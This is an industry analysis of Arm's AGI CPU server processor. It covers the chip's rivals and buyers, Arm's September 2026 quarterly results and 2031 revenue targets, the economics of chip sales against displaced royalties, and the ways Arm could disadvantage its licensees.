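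Burke reports that nearly 100,000 customers already rent Amazon's Graviton chips, which account for more than half of the company's CPU demand. The Next Web reported in June that the data company Snowflake had committed $6 billion to Graviton. That is three times the demand Arm reported for the AGI CPU, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a rental price also covers the rest of the server, the building, the power and the staff. Renting suits companies whose needs vary, but a company that keeps its servers busy all year may save money by buying them, if they are available.

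The AGI CPU also lets other cloud companies, such as Oracle and Verda, compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft by renting out Arm-based servers without designing their own processors. A customer could then compare Oracle's AGI CPU service with Amazon's Graviton, and Arm would have supplied the technology for both.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also buy AGI CPUs, since they use Nvidia's processors despite having their own. Amazon is adding two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, along with Vera CPUs, some of them separate from the GPUs. Nvidia delivered its first Vera server to Amazon in August. Nvidia (2026) announced with its August results that Google and Microsoft run racks combining Vera with its latest accelerators.

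Licensees such as Amazon have less reason to buy Arm's AGI CPU than Nvidia's Vera. Vera offers Amazon a different core and a fast connection to Nvidia GPUs, while the AGI CPU has fewer of the same cores Amazon already puts in Graviton5. Amazon would also have to pay Arm's profit margin on the whole chip, whereas it now pays Arm only a royalty. It might still order some if it ran short of Graviton chips, but TSMC makes both chips, so Arm might have none to spare.

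Amazon, Google and Microsoft each gave Arm a statement for the launch, but none announced a purchase. Amazon's James Hamilton praised his company's Graviton chip and didn't mention Arm's. Google and Microsoft welcomed Arm's chip but also promoted their own, Axion and Cobalt.

The Next Web suggests that the three companies may have less reason to keep developing their own processors if Arm's chip does the same work at a similar price. That seems unlikely for Amazon, which relies on Graviton for most of its new capacity and can spread the design cost over a very large number of chips. Microsoft would have less design work to give up, because it builds Cobalt from one of Arm's compute subsystems. But if it switched, it would lose its say over the rest of the chip and depend on Arm's production schedule.

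### Ampere and Qualcomm

Unlike most of Arm's licensees, Ampere sells server processors to any buyer. SoftBank owns Ampere, so two companies in the same group now offer similar products to the same buyers. At Oracle, an early Ampere customer, the AGI CPU could take sales from Ampere as easily as from Intel or AMD. SoftBank would still get some of the profit from those sales, but it shares Arm's profits with other shareholders, while it owns all of Ampere.

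Qualcomm is returning to the server processor market. According to Burke, it has designed a rack that connects to Nvidia's systems through NVLink Fusion. That would give it a fast connection to Nvidia accelerators, which Arm hasn't announced for the AGI CPU. Like Nvidia, Qualcomm also designs its own cores, so its processor could differ from Arm's chip, which uses Neoverse cores. Its first customers will probably be companies that want an alternative to Vera but intend to keep using Nvidia's GPUs. Qualcomm would therefore compete with Nvidia at first, and with Arm if Qualcomm also sold the processor for ordinary servers.

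### Five kinds of buyer

Whether an AGI CPU takes a sale from Intel and AMD or from one of Arm's licensees depends on what the buyer would otherwise have used.

| Buyer | Examples | Alternatives to the AGI CPU | What it would mostly displace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with its own Arm-based chip | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Its own chip, Vera, x86 | Its own chip |
| Cloud company without one | Oracle, Verda | Vera, Ampere, x86 | Vera for AI, x86 for other work |
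| AI laboratory | OpenAI, Meta | Vera, rented Graviton, x86 | Licensees' chips |
| Enterprise | SAP, F5 | x86, rented cloud chips, Vera | x86 |
| Maker of accelerators | Cerebras, Positron, Rebellions | x86 | x86 |

Cloud companies without their own processor use CPUs both for AI and for ordinary websites and databases. For AI, many buy complete Nvidia systems and can easily add separate Vera servers from the same supplier. CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale appear on Nvidia's customer lists but not on Arm's, while Verda plans to use both chips. For websites and databases, the usual alternative to Arm's chip is an x86 server, so Arm is most likely to take sales from Intel and AMD there.

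ByteDance is a customer for the AGI CPU, plans to use Vera, and is designing its own processors, so it doesn't clearly belong to either group of cloud companies. If one of its own processors succeeds, it will probably replace some of the chips ByteDance now buys from Arm and Nvidia.

Arm and Nvidia compete most directly for AI laboratories, because both advertise their chips for running agents. OpenAI plans to use the AGI CPU to coordinate its workloads and has also received some of the first Vera chips. Meta has agreed to buy next-generation CPUs from both AMD and Nvidia, according to Burke, in addition to renting Graviton5 and working with Arm. Meta first considered licensing a compute subsystem, which would have given it its own server chip, like Microsoft's. To some extent, then, the AGI CPU took the place of a licensee's chip.

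Enterprises mostly own x86 servers, so an AGI CPU in an enterprise's data center will usually replace an Intel or AMD processor. Arm may find it hard to reach these customers before Nvidia does. Dell and HPE, two of the largest server makers, are offering ordinary servers with Vera but aren't among the manufacturers Arm has named for its own chip. Lenovo and Supermicro sell servers with either chip. Nvidia calls Vera the first standard CPU option beyond x86 from the large manufacturers, though Lenovo and Supermicro were taking orders for AGI CPU servers two months earlier.

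The supercomputing center DKRZ has picked Vera, while the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing is evaluating the AGI CPU. Bristol already runs more than 500,000 Arm cores, so if it bought Arm's chip, the chip might well replace a licensee's product instead of an x86 one.

Accelerator makers have the strongest reason to prefer Arm. They compete with Nvidia, so buying Vera would mean depending on their main rival for an essential part. AMD also competes with them in accelerators. Arm doesn't sell accelerators, although SoftBank owns Graphcore, which designs them. FuriosaAI, an accelerator maker that isn't among the twelve named customers, said at the launch that the AGI CPU would let it offer complete systems. Accelerator makers would otherwise mostly use x86, so Arm can sell to them without taking much business from its licensees. However, they are much smaller than Meta or Oracle and would probably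 buy far fewer chips.

### Does Arm serve buyers that its licensees don't?

Shortly after the launch, Thornton argued that Arm was entering a market its customers did not serve, and gave Cloudflare and SAP as examples of companies without a supplier. Burke gives a similar account, in which Nvidia supplies CPUs that work closely with its GPUs, the large cloud companies handle cloud applications, and Arm sells to companies that want separate racks of CPUs for agents.

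The customer list only partly supports this argument. At least seven of the twelve named companies use Arm-based processors from a licensee or are considering them.

| Company | Plans for the AGI CPU | Arm-based chips from licensees |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Lead customer | Working to deploy Vera; renting Graviton5 |
| OpenAI | Will use it to coordinate AI workloads | Received some of the first Vera chips |
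| Oracle | Will offer it in its cloud | Receiving Vera; started using Ampere earlier |
| ByteDance | Customer | Plans to deploy Vera |
| Cloudflare | Launch customer | Plans to deploy Vera |
| Verda | Will deploy it for agents | Will deploy Vera |
| SAP | Launch customer | Runs its HANA database on Graviton |

The table includes both of Thornton's examples, Cloudflare and SAP. Nvidia named Cloudflare as a future Vera user two months after Thornton spoke, so Cloudflare now has at least two potential suppliers of Arm-based merchant chips. SAP's case is closer to what Thornton described, because it has used Graviton successfully but Amazon won't sell it Graviton servers for its own data centers. But even SAP could buy Vera servers from Dell or HPE.

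The other five companies are Cerebras, F5, Positron, Rebellions and SK Telecom. None of them appears on Nvidia's lists of Vera customers, although SK Telecom has a partnership with Nvidia to build AI data centers. Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions make accelerators, so they have good reason to avoid Nvidia.

Arm and Nvidia share customers, but that doesn't prove that Arm is taking sales from Nvidia. Large companies often buy from several suppliers, especially during a shortage, and Oracle may want every Vera and AGI CPU it can get. But Nvidia also sells separate racks of CPUs for agents, a market that Arm treats as unserved.

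The argument works better for companies that want an Arm-based processor in their own data centers but use non-Nvidia accelerators. Meta's MTIA servers fit this description, as do systems from Positron and Rebellions. Ampere already sold to this group, but it was a small supplier compared with Nvidia or the large cloud companies.

Arm also had a better case for making its own chip when it started the project. It was discussing a complete chip with Meta by mid-2025, at least six months before Huang announced that Nvidia would sell Vera separately. When Arm makes its first commercial deliveries in early 2027, Nvidia will have been shipping Vera for at least four months, to some of the same customers.

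## What does Arm gain and lose by selling its own chip?

Arm should make three to eight times as much gross profit on an AGI CPU as it would collect in royalties on a similar chip from a licensee, so it comes out ahead even when it takes the sale from a licensee. The bigger financial risks are that Arm sells too few chips to cover its costs, or that licensees respond by leaving. On rough assumptions, the first chip could make up for losing only about 4% of Arm's royalties, while a chip business as large as the one Arm plans for 2031 could make up for losing more than half.

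### The September 2026 quarter

Arm's results for the quarter ended September 30, 2026 show what it earns before any significant chip sales. The figures come from 凤凰网 and Quartr's *Arm (ARM) investor relations material* and follow standard US accounting rules.

| | Quarter to September 30, 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,443 million | +27% |
| Licensing and other | $773 million | +50% |
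| Royalties | $670 million | +8% |
| Research and development | $857 million | +24% |
| Operating profit | $201 million | +23% |
| Net profit | $130 million | −45% |

Arm's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 97.1%, because a core costs very little to deliver to another customer once Arm has designed it. Arm spends most of its money on engineers, and research and development took 59% of revenue. Operating profit rose, so the fall in net profit came from items outside the day-to-day business, such as tax or investments. Operating profit was $638 million on the adjusted basis Arm prefers, which excludes costs such as shares granted to employees.

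About five-sixths of the revenue growth came from licensing. *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* (Hsiao, 2026) contrasts these deals with Arm's recurring royalty income. Licensing revenue fluctuates because a few large contracts can land in the same quarter. This quarter it was about $100 million above Arm's expectation, partly because customers made long-term commitments earlier than planned, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*. The annualized value of Arm's license contracts grew by only 12%, which is probably a better guide to the underlying trend than the 50% growth in licensing revenue. SoftBank contributed $209 million, or 27% of the quarter's licensing revenue.

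### Slow phone royalties

Arm collected about $50 million less in royalties than the $721 million analysts had expected. The main cause was the price of memory, which has forced phone makers to raise their own prices, so they sell fewer phones.

Arm has been offsetting weak phone sales with higher royalty rates. It roughly doubled its rate when customers moved to Armv9, the latest version of its instruction set, and doubled it again for compute subsystems. In July, Haas expected phone royalties to grow by at least 10% in a shrinking market. But in the September quarter, royalties from phones and other consumer devices were roughly flat. Arm can't quickly raise rates further, because it has agreed on the rates for about 65% of the consumer-device royalties it forecasts through fiscal 2031.

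Arm's royalty forecast for the fiscal year has weakened too. Arm began the year expecting growth of about 20%, and in July Child lowered that to the high teens. Arm now expects royalties to grow by low single digits in the December quarter. They would then have to grow by about 40% in the final quarter for the year's growth to reach even 18%.

Data center royalties doubled, but from a small base. Total royalties grew by about $50 million, so if consumer royalties were flat, data centers added at most that much. Their royalties for the quarter would then be no more than about $100 million, or 15% of the total. If consumer royalties fell slightly, the data center figure would be somewhat higher. Data centers are growing fast enough to matter a great deal in a few years, but they can't yet make up for a poor year in phones.

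Selling chips would bring in money faster than collecting royalties. At the midpoint of Arm's expected margin range, $2 billion of AGI CPU sales would produce $700 million of gross profit. Data center royalties at the September rate come to at most about $400 million a year. In Arm's March investor presentation, Child estimated that even if every hyperscaler used a compute subsystem for its own server chips, a 10% royalty would give Arm only $2.4 billion a year. Selling the finished chips would let Arm compete for the full $24 billion.

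### The 2031 targets

Arm aims for $25 billion of revenue in fiscal 2031, about five times its fiscal 2026 revenue. Fiscal 2031 ends on March 31, 2031, so three-quarters of it falls in calendar 2030. The gross and operating profit totals below are calculated from Arm's minimum margins.

| Fiscal 2031 target | Licensing and royalties | Chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
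| Gross margin | 99% | At least 50% | About 70% |
| Gross profit | $9.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Operating margin, adjusted | Over 65% | Over 30% | About 44% |
| Operating profit, adjusted | $6.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $11 billion |

Chips would bring in 60% of the revenue but only 41% of the operating profit. Arm's overall gross margin would fall from 97% to about 70%. The lower margin would be a sign of success, because total profit would be much higher.

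The nearer target is up to $2 billion in revenue from the AGI CPU across fiscal 2027 and 2028. Deliveries start only in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, so nearly all of this revenue must come between April 2027 and March 2028. Sales would then have to roughly double every year for three years to reach $15 billion. In March, Arm expected the market for data center CPUs to exceed $100 billion by then, so it would need a share of up to 15%. On Arm's July call, Child cited newer estimates of about $220 billion, which would lower the necessary share to 7%. He said Arm had higher internal targets but was focusing on reaching $2 billion first.

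To reach $15 billion a year at $2,000 each, Arm would have to sell 7.5 million processors annually. Child expects the average price to rise as the chips become more complex, which would reduce the number needed. Investors may not be able to track early sales, because Arm plans to report chip revenue separately only when it reaches 10% of total revenue, which Child expects in fiscal 2028. Arm has promised more detail on revenue and margins with its next results, due on February 3, 2027.

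### A lower margin on the first chip

The 50% gross margin in Arm's March presentation is a target for later chips. Arm has since given lower figures for the AGI CPU.

| When Arm gave the figure | Expected gross margin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | At least 50% | All chips in fiscal 2031 |
| July 2026 | High 30s to low 40s | First chip, through fiscal 2028 |
| November 2026 | 30–40% | First chip |

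On a $1,000 chip, Arm would therefore make $300 to $400 at first, less than the $500 in its March example. The November range, as AlphaSense summarized it, also starts lower than July's. Arm said in July that it was still deciding how much of the increase in component prices to pass on, and warned in November that memory and other supply costs could reduce margins.

Arm plans to reach a 50% gross margin by taking over work that an outside chip-design company did on the AGI CPU, which it expects to take a couple of years. Paying its own engineers to do that work will offset some of the saving. Their pay counts as research and development and doesn't reduce gross margin, so gross margin could improve by more than profit does.

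### What one displaced royalty costs

Child told investors that the chip business adds to the licensing business and doesn't displace it. He accepted that some customers might switch from licensing Arm's designs to buying its finished chips, but said Arm would earn more if they did.

Suppose Arm sells a chip at price P and keeps a share m as gross profit. A licensee's chip at a similar price would have paid Arm a royalty at rate r. If d is the chance that Arm's sale displaced such a chip, Arm's average net gain per sale is:

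**mP − d × rP**

The table assumes a price of $1,000 and a gross margin of 35%, the middle of the November range. The royalty rates of 5% for a core license and 10% for a compute subsystem are Arm's own examples.

| Chance that the sale displaced a licensee's chip | Net gain at a 5% royalty | Net gain at a 10% royalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $350 | $350 |
| 50% | $325 | $300 |
| 100% | $300 | $250 |

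Even if every sale replaced a licensee's chip at the higher royalty, Arm would keep $250 of its $350. It would lose money on a sale only if the royalty rate were higher than its own margin.

The chance that Arm's chip displaces a licensee's is hard to estimate. At least seven of the twelve companies named as customers also use or are considering Arm-based chips from licensees, which would suggest nearly 60%. That is probably too high while processors are scarce, because Nvidia can sell any Vera chip that Arm displaces to another buyer, and Arm still collects the royalty. The royalty on Vera is probably also below 5%, because Nvidia designs the cores itself.

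### How many royalties could Arm afford to lose?

When a licensee loses a sale to the AGI CPU, Arm loses one royalty. If the licensee stops using Arm's designs, Arm loses the royalties on all of that licensee's future chips, including those that would not have competed with the AGI CPU. At a 5% royalty, seven lost royalties cancel out the profit from one $1,000 chip.

The next table estimates how much royalty income Arm could lose to departing licensees before the chip business left it worse off. It makes two deliberately cautious assumptions, that half of Arm's chip sales displace a licensee's chip and that the royalty would have been 10%. For the first chip, it also assumes a design cost of $500 million, which is between IBS's estimates for older and newer manufacturing processes. For fiscal 2031, the gap between Arm's gross and operating margin targets implies operating costs of about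 $3 billion.

| | First chip, fiscal 2027–28 | Fiscal 2031, target met | Fiscal 2031, half the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip revenue | $2 billion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Gross profit | $700 million (35%) | $7.5 billion (50%) | $3.75 billion (50%) |
| Design and operating costs | $500 million | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Displaced royalties | $100 million | $750 million | $375 million |
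| Royalties Arm could lose and break even | $100 million | $3.75 billion | $375 million |
| Arm's yearly royalties | $2.6 billion | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Share Arm could lose | 4% | 58% | 6% |

Arm collected the $2.6 billion in fiscal 2026. The $6.5 billion follows from its forecast that royalties will grow by 20% a year.

If Arm meets its sales target, losing licensees is very unlikely to cancel out the gain from the chip. Arm would have to lose 58% of its royalties, which would require phone makers to leave as well, and the AGI CPU doesn't compete with them. If sales reached only half the target and costs stayed the same, losing 6% of royalties would cancel out the gain. Below about $6.7 billion in sales, the chip business would lose money even if every licensee stayed, though Arm would probably cut its spending before that happened.

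The first chip could cover only $100 million in lost royalties, about a quarter of a year's data center royalties at the September rate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft pay the most in these royalties, and Nvidia's payments are growing quickly, so losing one of these companies could use up the whole amount. Arm would also lose that income every year, while it pays the design cost only once.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed design cost. Arm built the chip from a subsystem it had already developed for licensees, so the extra cost may have been well below $500 million. If it was $250 million, Arm could afford to lose $350 million in royalties, or 13% of the total. But the example ignores license fees, which a departing customer would eventually stop paying too. Those fees brought in $2.31 billion in fiscal 2026, almost as much as royalties. The $100 million in the table is only 2% of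 royalties and license fees combined.

Existing contracts should slow any loss of royalties. Arm has agreed the rates for about 85% of the data center royalties it forecasts over the five years to fiscal 2031, but an agreed rate doesn't oblige a customer to keep shipping Arm-based chips. A licensee would need several years to design and introduce a replacement, so Arm could report good chip profits long before it saw the full loss of royalties. Customers were still signing up in the September quarter, when Arm added three of the annual subscriptions that cover most of its catalogue and four licenses for compute subsystems.

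### Unsold chips, scarce memory and few buyers

The formula covers only chips that Arm sells. At a 35% margin, a $1,000 chip costs $650 to make, so Arm has to sell 65% of the chips in an order at full price to recover the cost of making them all.

Arm has to order well before it delivers, so it could be left with excess stock if demand falls in between, though that seems unlikely during a shortage. In its annual report, Arm warns that customers may hold back purchases when they expect a new product. It plans to sample a second chip in 2027, just as it needs the first to sell in volume.

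Arm also has to pay manufacturers before it receives money from customers. Producing $2 billion worth of chips at a 35% margin would cost $1.3 billion, more than the $1.1 billion of free cash flow Arm generated in the year to September. Arm wouldn't need all of it at once, and it held $3.6 billion in cash and short-term investments. At the 2031 target, manufacturing would cost up to $7.5 billion a year, and Arm would have to commit much of that in advance to secure capacity.

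When an analyst asked on the July call whether one missing component could delay everything else, Haas said there was no single point of failure. In November, though, Arm acknowledged that AMD had a longer history in processors, established supplier relationships and capacity it had already bought.

The chip also does little to protect Arm from the memory shortage. At 12 memory modules per processor, $2 billion of AGI CPUs at $2,000 each would need 12 million modules. Child said in March that memory, not a lack of customers, was the biggest challenge for the chip. A long shortage could therefore hurt both royalties and chip sales.

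Arm already depends on a few large customers. Its top five, including SoftBank and Arm China, which licenses Arm's designs in China, provided 57% of revenue in fiscal 2026. The chip business could be just as concentrated, with Meta as the lead customer. Meta has several other suppliers, so it can bargain for a lower price. A 5% discount on a $1,000 chip would cost Arm $50, as much as the royalty it would lose if that chip replaced one made by a company that licenses Arm's cores. Burke expects competition to reduce margins across the server CPU market. If he is right, price cuts may cost Arm more than lost royalties do.

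### What analysts and investors think

Arm gets paid whether a customer chooses the AGI CPU or a licensee's processor, and Burke argues that this protects it from the winner-takes-all competition among Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The protection is only partial, because Arm would receive $50 or $100 instead of $350 if the customer chose a licensee's processor, and nothing if the customer chose x86. Burke also warns that licensees might see the chip as an encroachment, and that customers might press Arm not to sell to rival cloud companies. Futurum's later note, *Arm Q1 FY 2027* (2026), names supply and execution as the main limits on the business.

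Investors have worried about supply since the spring. Quartz (2026) reported that Arm's shares fell 5.6% before the market opened the day after its May results, despite record revenue.

In November, the main concern was royalties rather than the AGI CPU. Goldman Sachs kept its "sell" rating and $160 price target after the results (羅, 2026, *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*). It said the shortfall in royalties partly offset the good news from licensing, and it expected the shares to stay within a range even though Arm's forecast was slightly above the market's. It said investors would next watch the supply of AGI CPUs, the phone market and the royalty outlook.

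Some commentators think Arm's licensing business is itself at risk. 金融界's *Arm赚翻了，却要“砸”客户的饭碗* (2026) likened Arm's gross margin to a money-printing machine and, in its headline, accused Arm of threatening its customers' livelihoods.

Arm's share price fell sharply later in the month. In *Arm Just Dropped 21% in a Month*, Moadel (2026) contrasted a stretched valuation with a strong business pipeline. Two days later, AktienCheck's *Arm Aktie* (2026) reported a closing price of $152.20, below Goldman's target and 66% below the shares' high.

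The price was still about 73 times Arm's adjusted annual earnings, estimated by multiplying the September quarter's $0.52 a share by four. Arm's 2031 targets include earnings of more than $9 a share, which would lower the ratio to 17. If chips supply 41% of that profit, the same as their share of the operating profit target, licensing and royalties would earn about $5.30 a share. An investor who expected no profit from chips would then be paying 29 times earnings that are more than four years away.

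## What can licensees fear, and what can they do?

Licensees' contracts protect them fairly well against sudden royalty increases and late deliveries. They offer less protection if Arm gives licensees weaker support or uses what it knows about their future products to improve its own chip. There is little evidence so far that Arm has done either to help the AGI CPU. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the most reason to worry because they build their processors around Arm's cores, while Nvidia and Qualcomm design their own server cores.

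SoftBank met little opposition when it bought Arm in 2016 because it didn't compete with Arm's customers, as Fortune (2020) recalled when Nvidia tried to buy the company. Arm now competes with some of those customers itself, and it warns in its annual report that they could end or reduce the relationship, move to another architecture, hide their product plans, demand better terms or sue.

### When would harming a licensee pay?

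Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses its control over an input to weaken customers that compete with it. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if they stay in business. The competitors then charge more or sell less, and the company can raise its own price or take some of their customers. This can be cheaper than a price war, in which the company has to lose money on its own sales.

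Robert Bork and other Chicago school scholars argued that a monopoly supplier gains nothing by harming a customer that uses its input well, because it can usually take its profit through the input's price. But this assumes that the supplier can set the price freely, and Arm's contracts already fix the rates on most of the data center royalties it expects through fiscal 2031. Fixed rates protect licensees from price increases, but they give Arm more reason to harm them in other ways, because it earns much more on its own chip than from a royalty.

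To foreclose a licensee, Arm would need both the ability to harm it and an incentive to do so. Its ability depends on how much the licensee relies on Arm's designs and help. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the incentive. Suppose something Arm does costs a licensee some sales, and a share *a* of those buyers choose the AGI CPU at a similar price. With a royalty rate *r* and a gross margin *m*, Arm gains if:

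**a > r / m**

For example, a licensee that pays a 5% royalty might lose 100,000 sales of a $1,000 chip, which would cost Arm $5 million in royalties. If 20,000 of those buyers chose the AGI CPU, Arm would make $7 million at a 35% margin and come out $2 million ahead. If only 10,000 did, Arm would lose $1.5 million. The table gives the share of buyers Arm would need to win to break even. The 2% rate is only an illustration of what a company that designs its own cores might pay.

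| Royalty rate | Share needed at a 35% margin | Share needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (own cores, illustrative) | 6% | 4% |
| 5% (Arm's cores) | 14% | 10% |
| 10% (compute subsystem) | 29% | 20% |

Arm therefore has the least incentive to harm the licensees it could harm most easily. A company that uses a compute subsystem depends heavily on Arm, but it also pays the highest royalty. Arm would gain more by weakening Nvidia's Vera, because Nvidia probably pays a low royalty on it and Vera competes with the AGI CPU for many of the same customers. But Nvidia designs Vera's cores itself, so Arm has fewer ways to weaken it.

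Amazon, Google and Microsoft make processors only for their own data centers. If Amazon's Graviton fell behind, Amazon might buy more x86 processors or Vera chips instead of AGI CPUs. Arm would then gain few sales, so it would have little reason to weaken Graviton.

The chip shortage also reduces Arm's incentive to disadvantage its licensees for now. Arm has more demand than it can supply, so it couldn't serve many of the buyers a licensee lost. This protection may not last. Licensees need two to three years to turn a new core into a chip, so if Arm delayed a core today, the licensee would feel the effect in 2028 or 2029, when Arm expects supply to loosen.

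The calculation also leaves out how licensees would react. If Arm's treatment of one licensee persuaded others to leave, Arm could lose far more than it gained. Losing about 4% of its royalties could cancel out the gain from its first chip. In its May 2026 shareholder letter, Arm still called its licensed designs and subsystems "the foundation of our royalty growth".

### How licensees and buyers could benefit

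When a supplier also makes the finished product, the price can fall. Joseph Spengler explained why in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). If two companies each add a profit margin, the buyer pays both, and the final price is higher than a single company would choose. Arm pays no royalty on the AGI CPU, which saves it $50 to $100 on a $1,000 chip compared with a licensee that uses Arm's cores or a subsystem.

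Arm may not pass much of this on to buyers. It has no need to discount a chip it can't make enough of. It also loses a royalty whenever its chip displaces a licensee's, so it has a reason to keep its price high. Lower prices are more likely once supply improves.

Arm's executives argue that the chip will enlarge the market for everyone. At the launch event, Haas gave the example of SAP, which might run some of its software on AGI CPUs in its own buildings and the rest in Amazon's cloud, giving Amazon business it wouldn't otherwise have had. Awad added that more than 10,000 companies already use Arm-based processors in the cloud but lack a similar product for their own data centers, according to Arm's transcript. If these companies adapt more software to Arm, Graviton and Vera will be able to run it too.

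In an interview with WIRED, recounted by Zuhair in *ARM’s CEO Rene Haas Says the ‘AGI CPU’ Will Bite*, Haas also compared the chip to Microsoft's Surface laptops and Google's Pixel phones. Both companies supply operating systems to manufacturers and also sell their own devices. The comparison offers licensees little reassurance because Arm wants chips to provide 60% of its revenue by fiscal 2031, so it will be trying to win large orders, not just selling a few chips to show what its designs can do.

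Haas told Thompson that making chips would also help Arm improve the designs it licenses. This is plausible because Arm will find problems in production and in customers' data centers that it might otherwise never see. How much licensees benefit depends on how soon Arm shares what it learns.

### Which licensees are exposed

Arm could favor its own chip mainly by charging licensees higher royalties, holding back new cores from them, giving them weaker support, or using what it knows of their plans. The table gives a rough judgment of how exposed each kind of licensee is.

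| Kind of license | Examples | Higher royalties | Late cores | Weaker support | Use of its plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture license | Nvidia's Vera, Qualcomm, Apple | When the contract ends | Low | Medium | Low |
| Core license | Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion | With a new contract | High | Medium | High |
| Compute subsystem | Microsoft's Cobalt | With a new contract | High | High | High |

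A long architecture license gives the most protection. Wilson reports in *Jensen Huang not modifying NVIDIA business plans & endeavors* that Huang said in 2022 that Nvidia would keep its 20-year license after the failed takeover. If the term began around the time of the attempt, it would last into the early 2040s. Arm disclosed in its 2023 prospectus that its agreement with Apple extends beyond 2040.

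One company can hold several kinds of license. PC Gamer's *Nvidia dumps its $140 million stake in Arm but licensing deals remain* points out that Nvidia designed the cores in its Vera server processor but used Arm's in GB10, its chip for small AI computers. The article adds that Nvidia's planned PC processor is the GB10 or a close relative of it. Nvidia therefore has more to fear from Arm in PCs than in servers, although Arm doesn't sell a PC chip.

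Smaller licensees often depend on Arm the most. ServeTheHome's *Arm Neoverse CSS N4 Launched for Next-Gen CPUs and DPUs* gives the example of XSight Labs, a start-up that used a compute subsystem to build a 64-core chip for network traffic. XSight couldn't easily replace Arm's work, but its chip does a different job from the AGI CPU, so Arm has little reason to harm the company. When a reporter asked at the launch about MediaTek and other partners, Awad said he saw no overlap "right now", because many of them build smaller or more specialized chips.

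### Higher royalties

If Arm doubled a 5% royalty, it would add $50 to the cost of a licensee's $1,000 chip but nothing to the cost of its own. A licensee that made a million of these chips a year would pay another $50 million. Arm can't do this soon for most server chips, because its existing contracts fix the rate. It could ask for more when a licensee needs a new contract or wants a newer design that its contract doesn't cover.

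Arm's large royalty increases for Armv9 and compute subsystems started before it sold chips, and phone makers paid them too. The increases show that Arm can charge more, but they don't suggest that it is singling out competitors of the AGI CPU.

Arm could also keep its rates unchanged but offer its best cores only in subsystems, which carry the higher royalty. A customer such as Amazon, which prefers to license only the core and design the rest, would then have to pay for design work it didn't want or use an older core. Contracts that fix a rate for each product would not necessarily prevent this.

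### New cores and CSS N4

At the launch, Stephen Nellis of Reuters asked Haas whether Arm's chip designers would get new technology at the same time as licensees. Haas replied that Arm has long-term agreements with detailed delivery schedules for both early test versions and production-ready ones. He promised that "nobody is going to get anything any earlier internally than folks get externally".

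Arm's record with its V3 core is consistent with that promise.

| Date | What licensees received or sold | What Arm did with its own chip |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Arm had announced the V3 core and CSS V3 | No chip announced |
| 2025 | Amazon and others could design V3 chips | Arm agreed to build a chip for Meta |
| March 2026 | Haas cited Amazon's Graviton5 as a 192-core chip | Arm announced the AGI CPU, with V3 cores |
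| September 2026 | Arm launched CSS N4 | Customers already had initial units |
| January–March 2027 | Graviton5 already in use | First commercial deliveries due |

Amazon had V3 cores in its own processor before Arm announced the AGI CPU. But this is a weak test of whether Arm gives licensees equal access, because Arm designed V3 before it agreed to make its own chip and so had little reason then to keep the core from anyone.

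Arm's chip also differs slightly from the version of CSS V3 that Arm offered licensees. Tom's Hardware's *Arm unveils next-gen Neoverse CPU cores and compute subsystems* described a subsystem with 64 cores, 12 memory channels and 64 lanes of PCIe 5. Each chiplet in the AGI CPU has 70 cores, including spares that let Arm work around faults, and the whole chip has 96 lanes of PCIe 6. Arm may offer licensees the larger version on request, and a company with a core license can choose its own number of cores, as Amazon did.

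Arm also finished its chip quickly. Arm's *Fastest path to production silicon for agentic AI data centers* says a subsystem can become a production chip in as little as 13 months, saving up to 80 engineering years. Arm announced a working AGI CPU about nine months after the mid-2025 discussions that Haas described, or 13 months after the first press reports of the project. Either way, Arm at least matched the best time it advertises to licensees. Its engineers already knew the subsystem thoroughly, so they would have an advantage even if licensees received it at the same time.

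CSS N4 is the first major server design Arm has launched for licensees since it announced its own chip. It can have 8 to 128 cores on each piece of silicon and run at up to 3.8 GHz. ServeTheHome reports that it supports up to 128 lanes of PCIe 7 and memory running at up to 12,000 million transfers a second, 36% faster than the fastest memory the AGI CPU supports. Arm also promises customers early access to development resources.

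So Arm hasn't kept its newest connections and memory technology for itself. Awad also said at the launch that a future subsystem would support Nvidia's NVLink, which Arm hasn't yet promised for its own processor. But licensees still have to turn N4 into finished chips, and even at Arm's fastest pace, a project that began in September 2026 wouldn't produce one until October 2027. By then Arm plans to be sampling its second chip, so N4 products will compete with that chip as well as the current one.

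N4 also differs from V3 in design, since Arm's N cores save power and space while its V cores are faster. In *Arm expands AI infrastructure for the agentic era with AGI CPU*, Awad recommends N4 for customers that want the most total work from the power they use, and the AGI CPU for agents that need quick responses. If Arm kept to this division, it would keep for its own chip the work it expects to grow fastest and leave networking and other specialized chips to licensees.

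Arm's roadmap includes CSS V4 and CSS V5 for licensees, which suggests that Arm doesn't plan to go that far. The timing of V4 will be a much better test than N4. If licensees receive V4 only after Arm has started sampling a chip that uses it, they could be a year or more behind even though Arm kept to its contracts.

### Weaker support

After receiving a design, a licensee still needs Arm's engineers to explain it, fix faults, supply software tools and advise on how to reach the advertised speed. A contract can require Arm to deliver a tested design by a certain day, but specifying how quickly a good engineer should answer a difficult question is much harder. Even a few months' delay could cause a cloud company to miss its schedule for new data centers.

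Nellis also asked whether Arm's chip team would tell the engineers who design the cores about anything useful it learned while building a processor, and whether they would then tell licensees. Haas answered the question about delivery dates but didn't say how Arm would share these lessons. This omission matters because such lessons could affect a chip's power use, speed or manufacturing yield without changing the design that licensees receive.

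Arm might also weaken its support unintentionally if the chip business needed its best engineers. The company has been hiring to avoid such a shortage. Its average number of employees rose 18%, from 7,676 to 9,024, in the year to March 2026, but the figures don't show how many work on licensees' projects.

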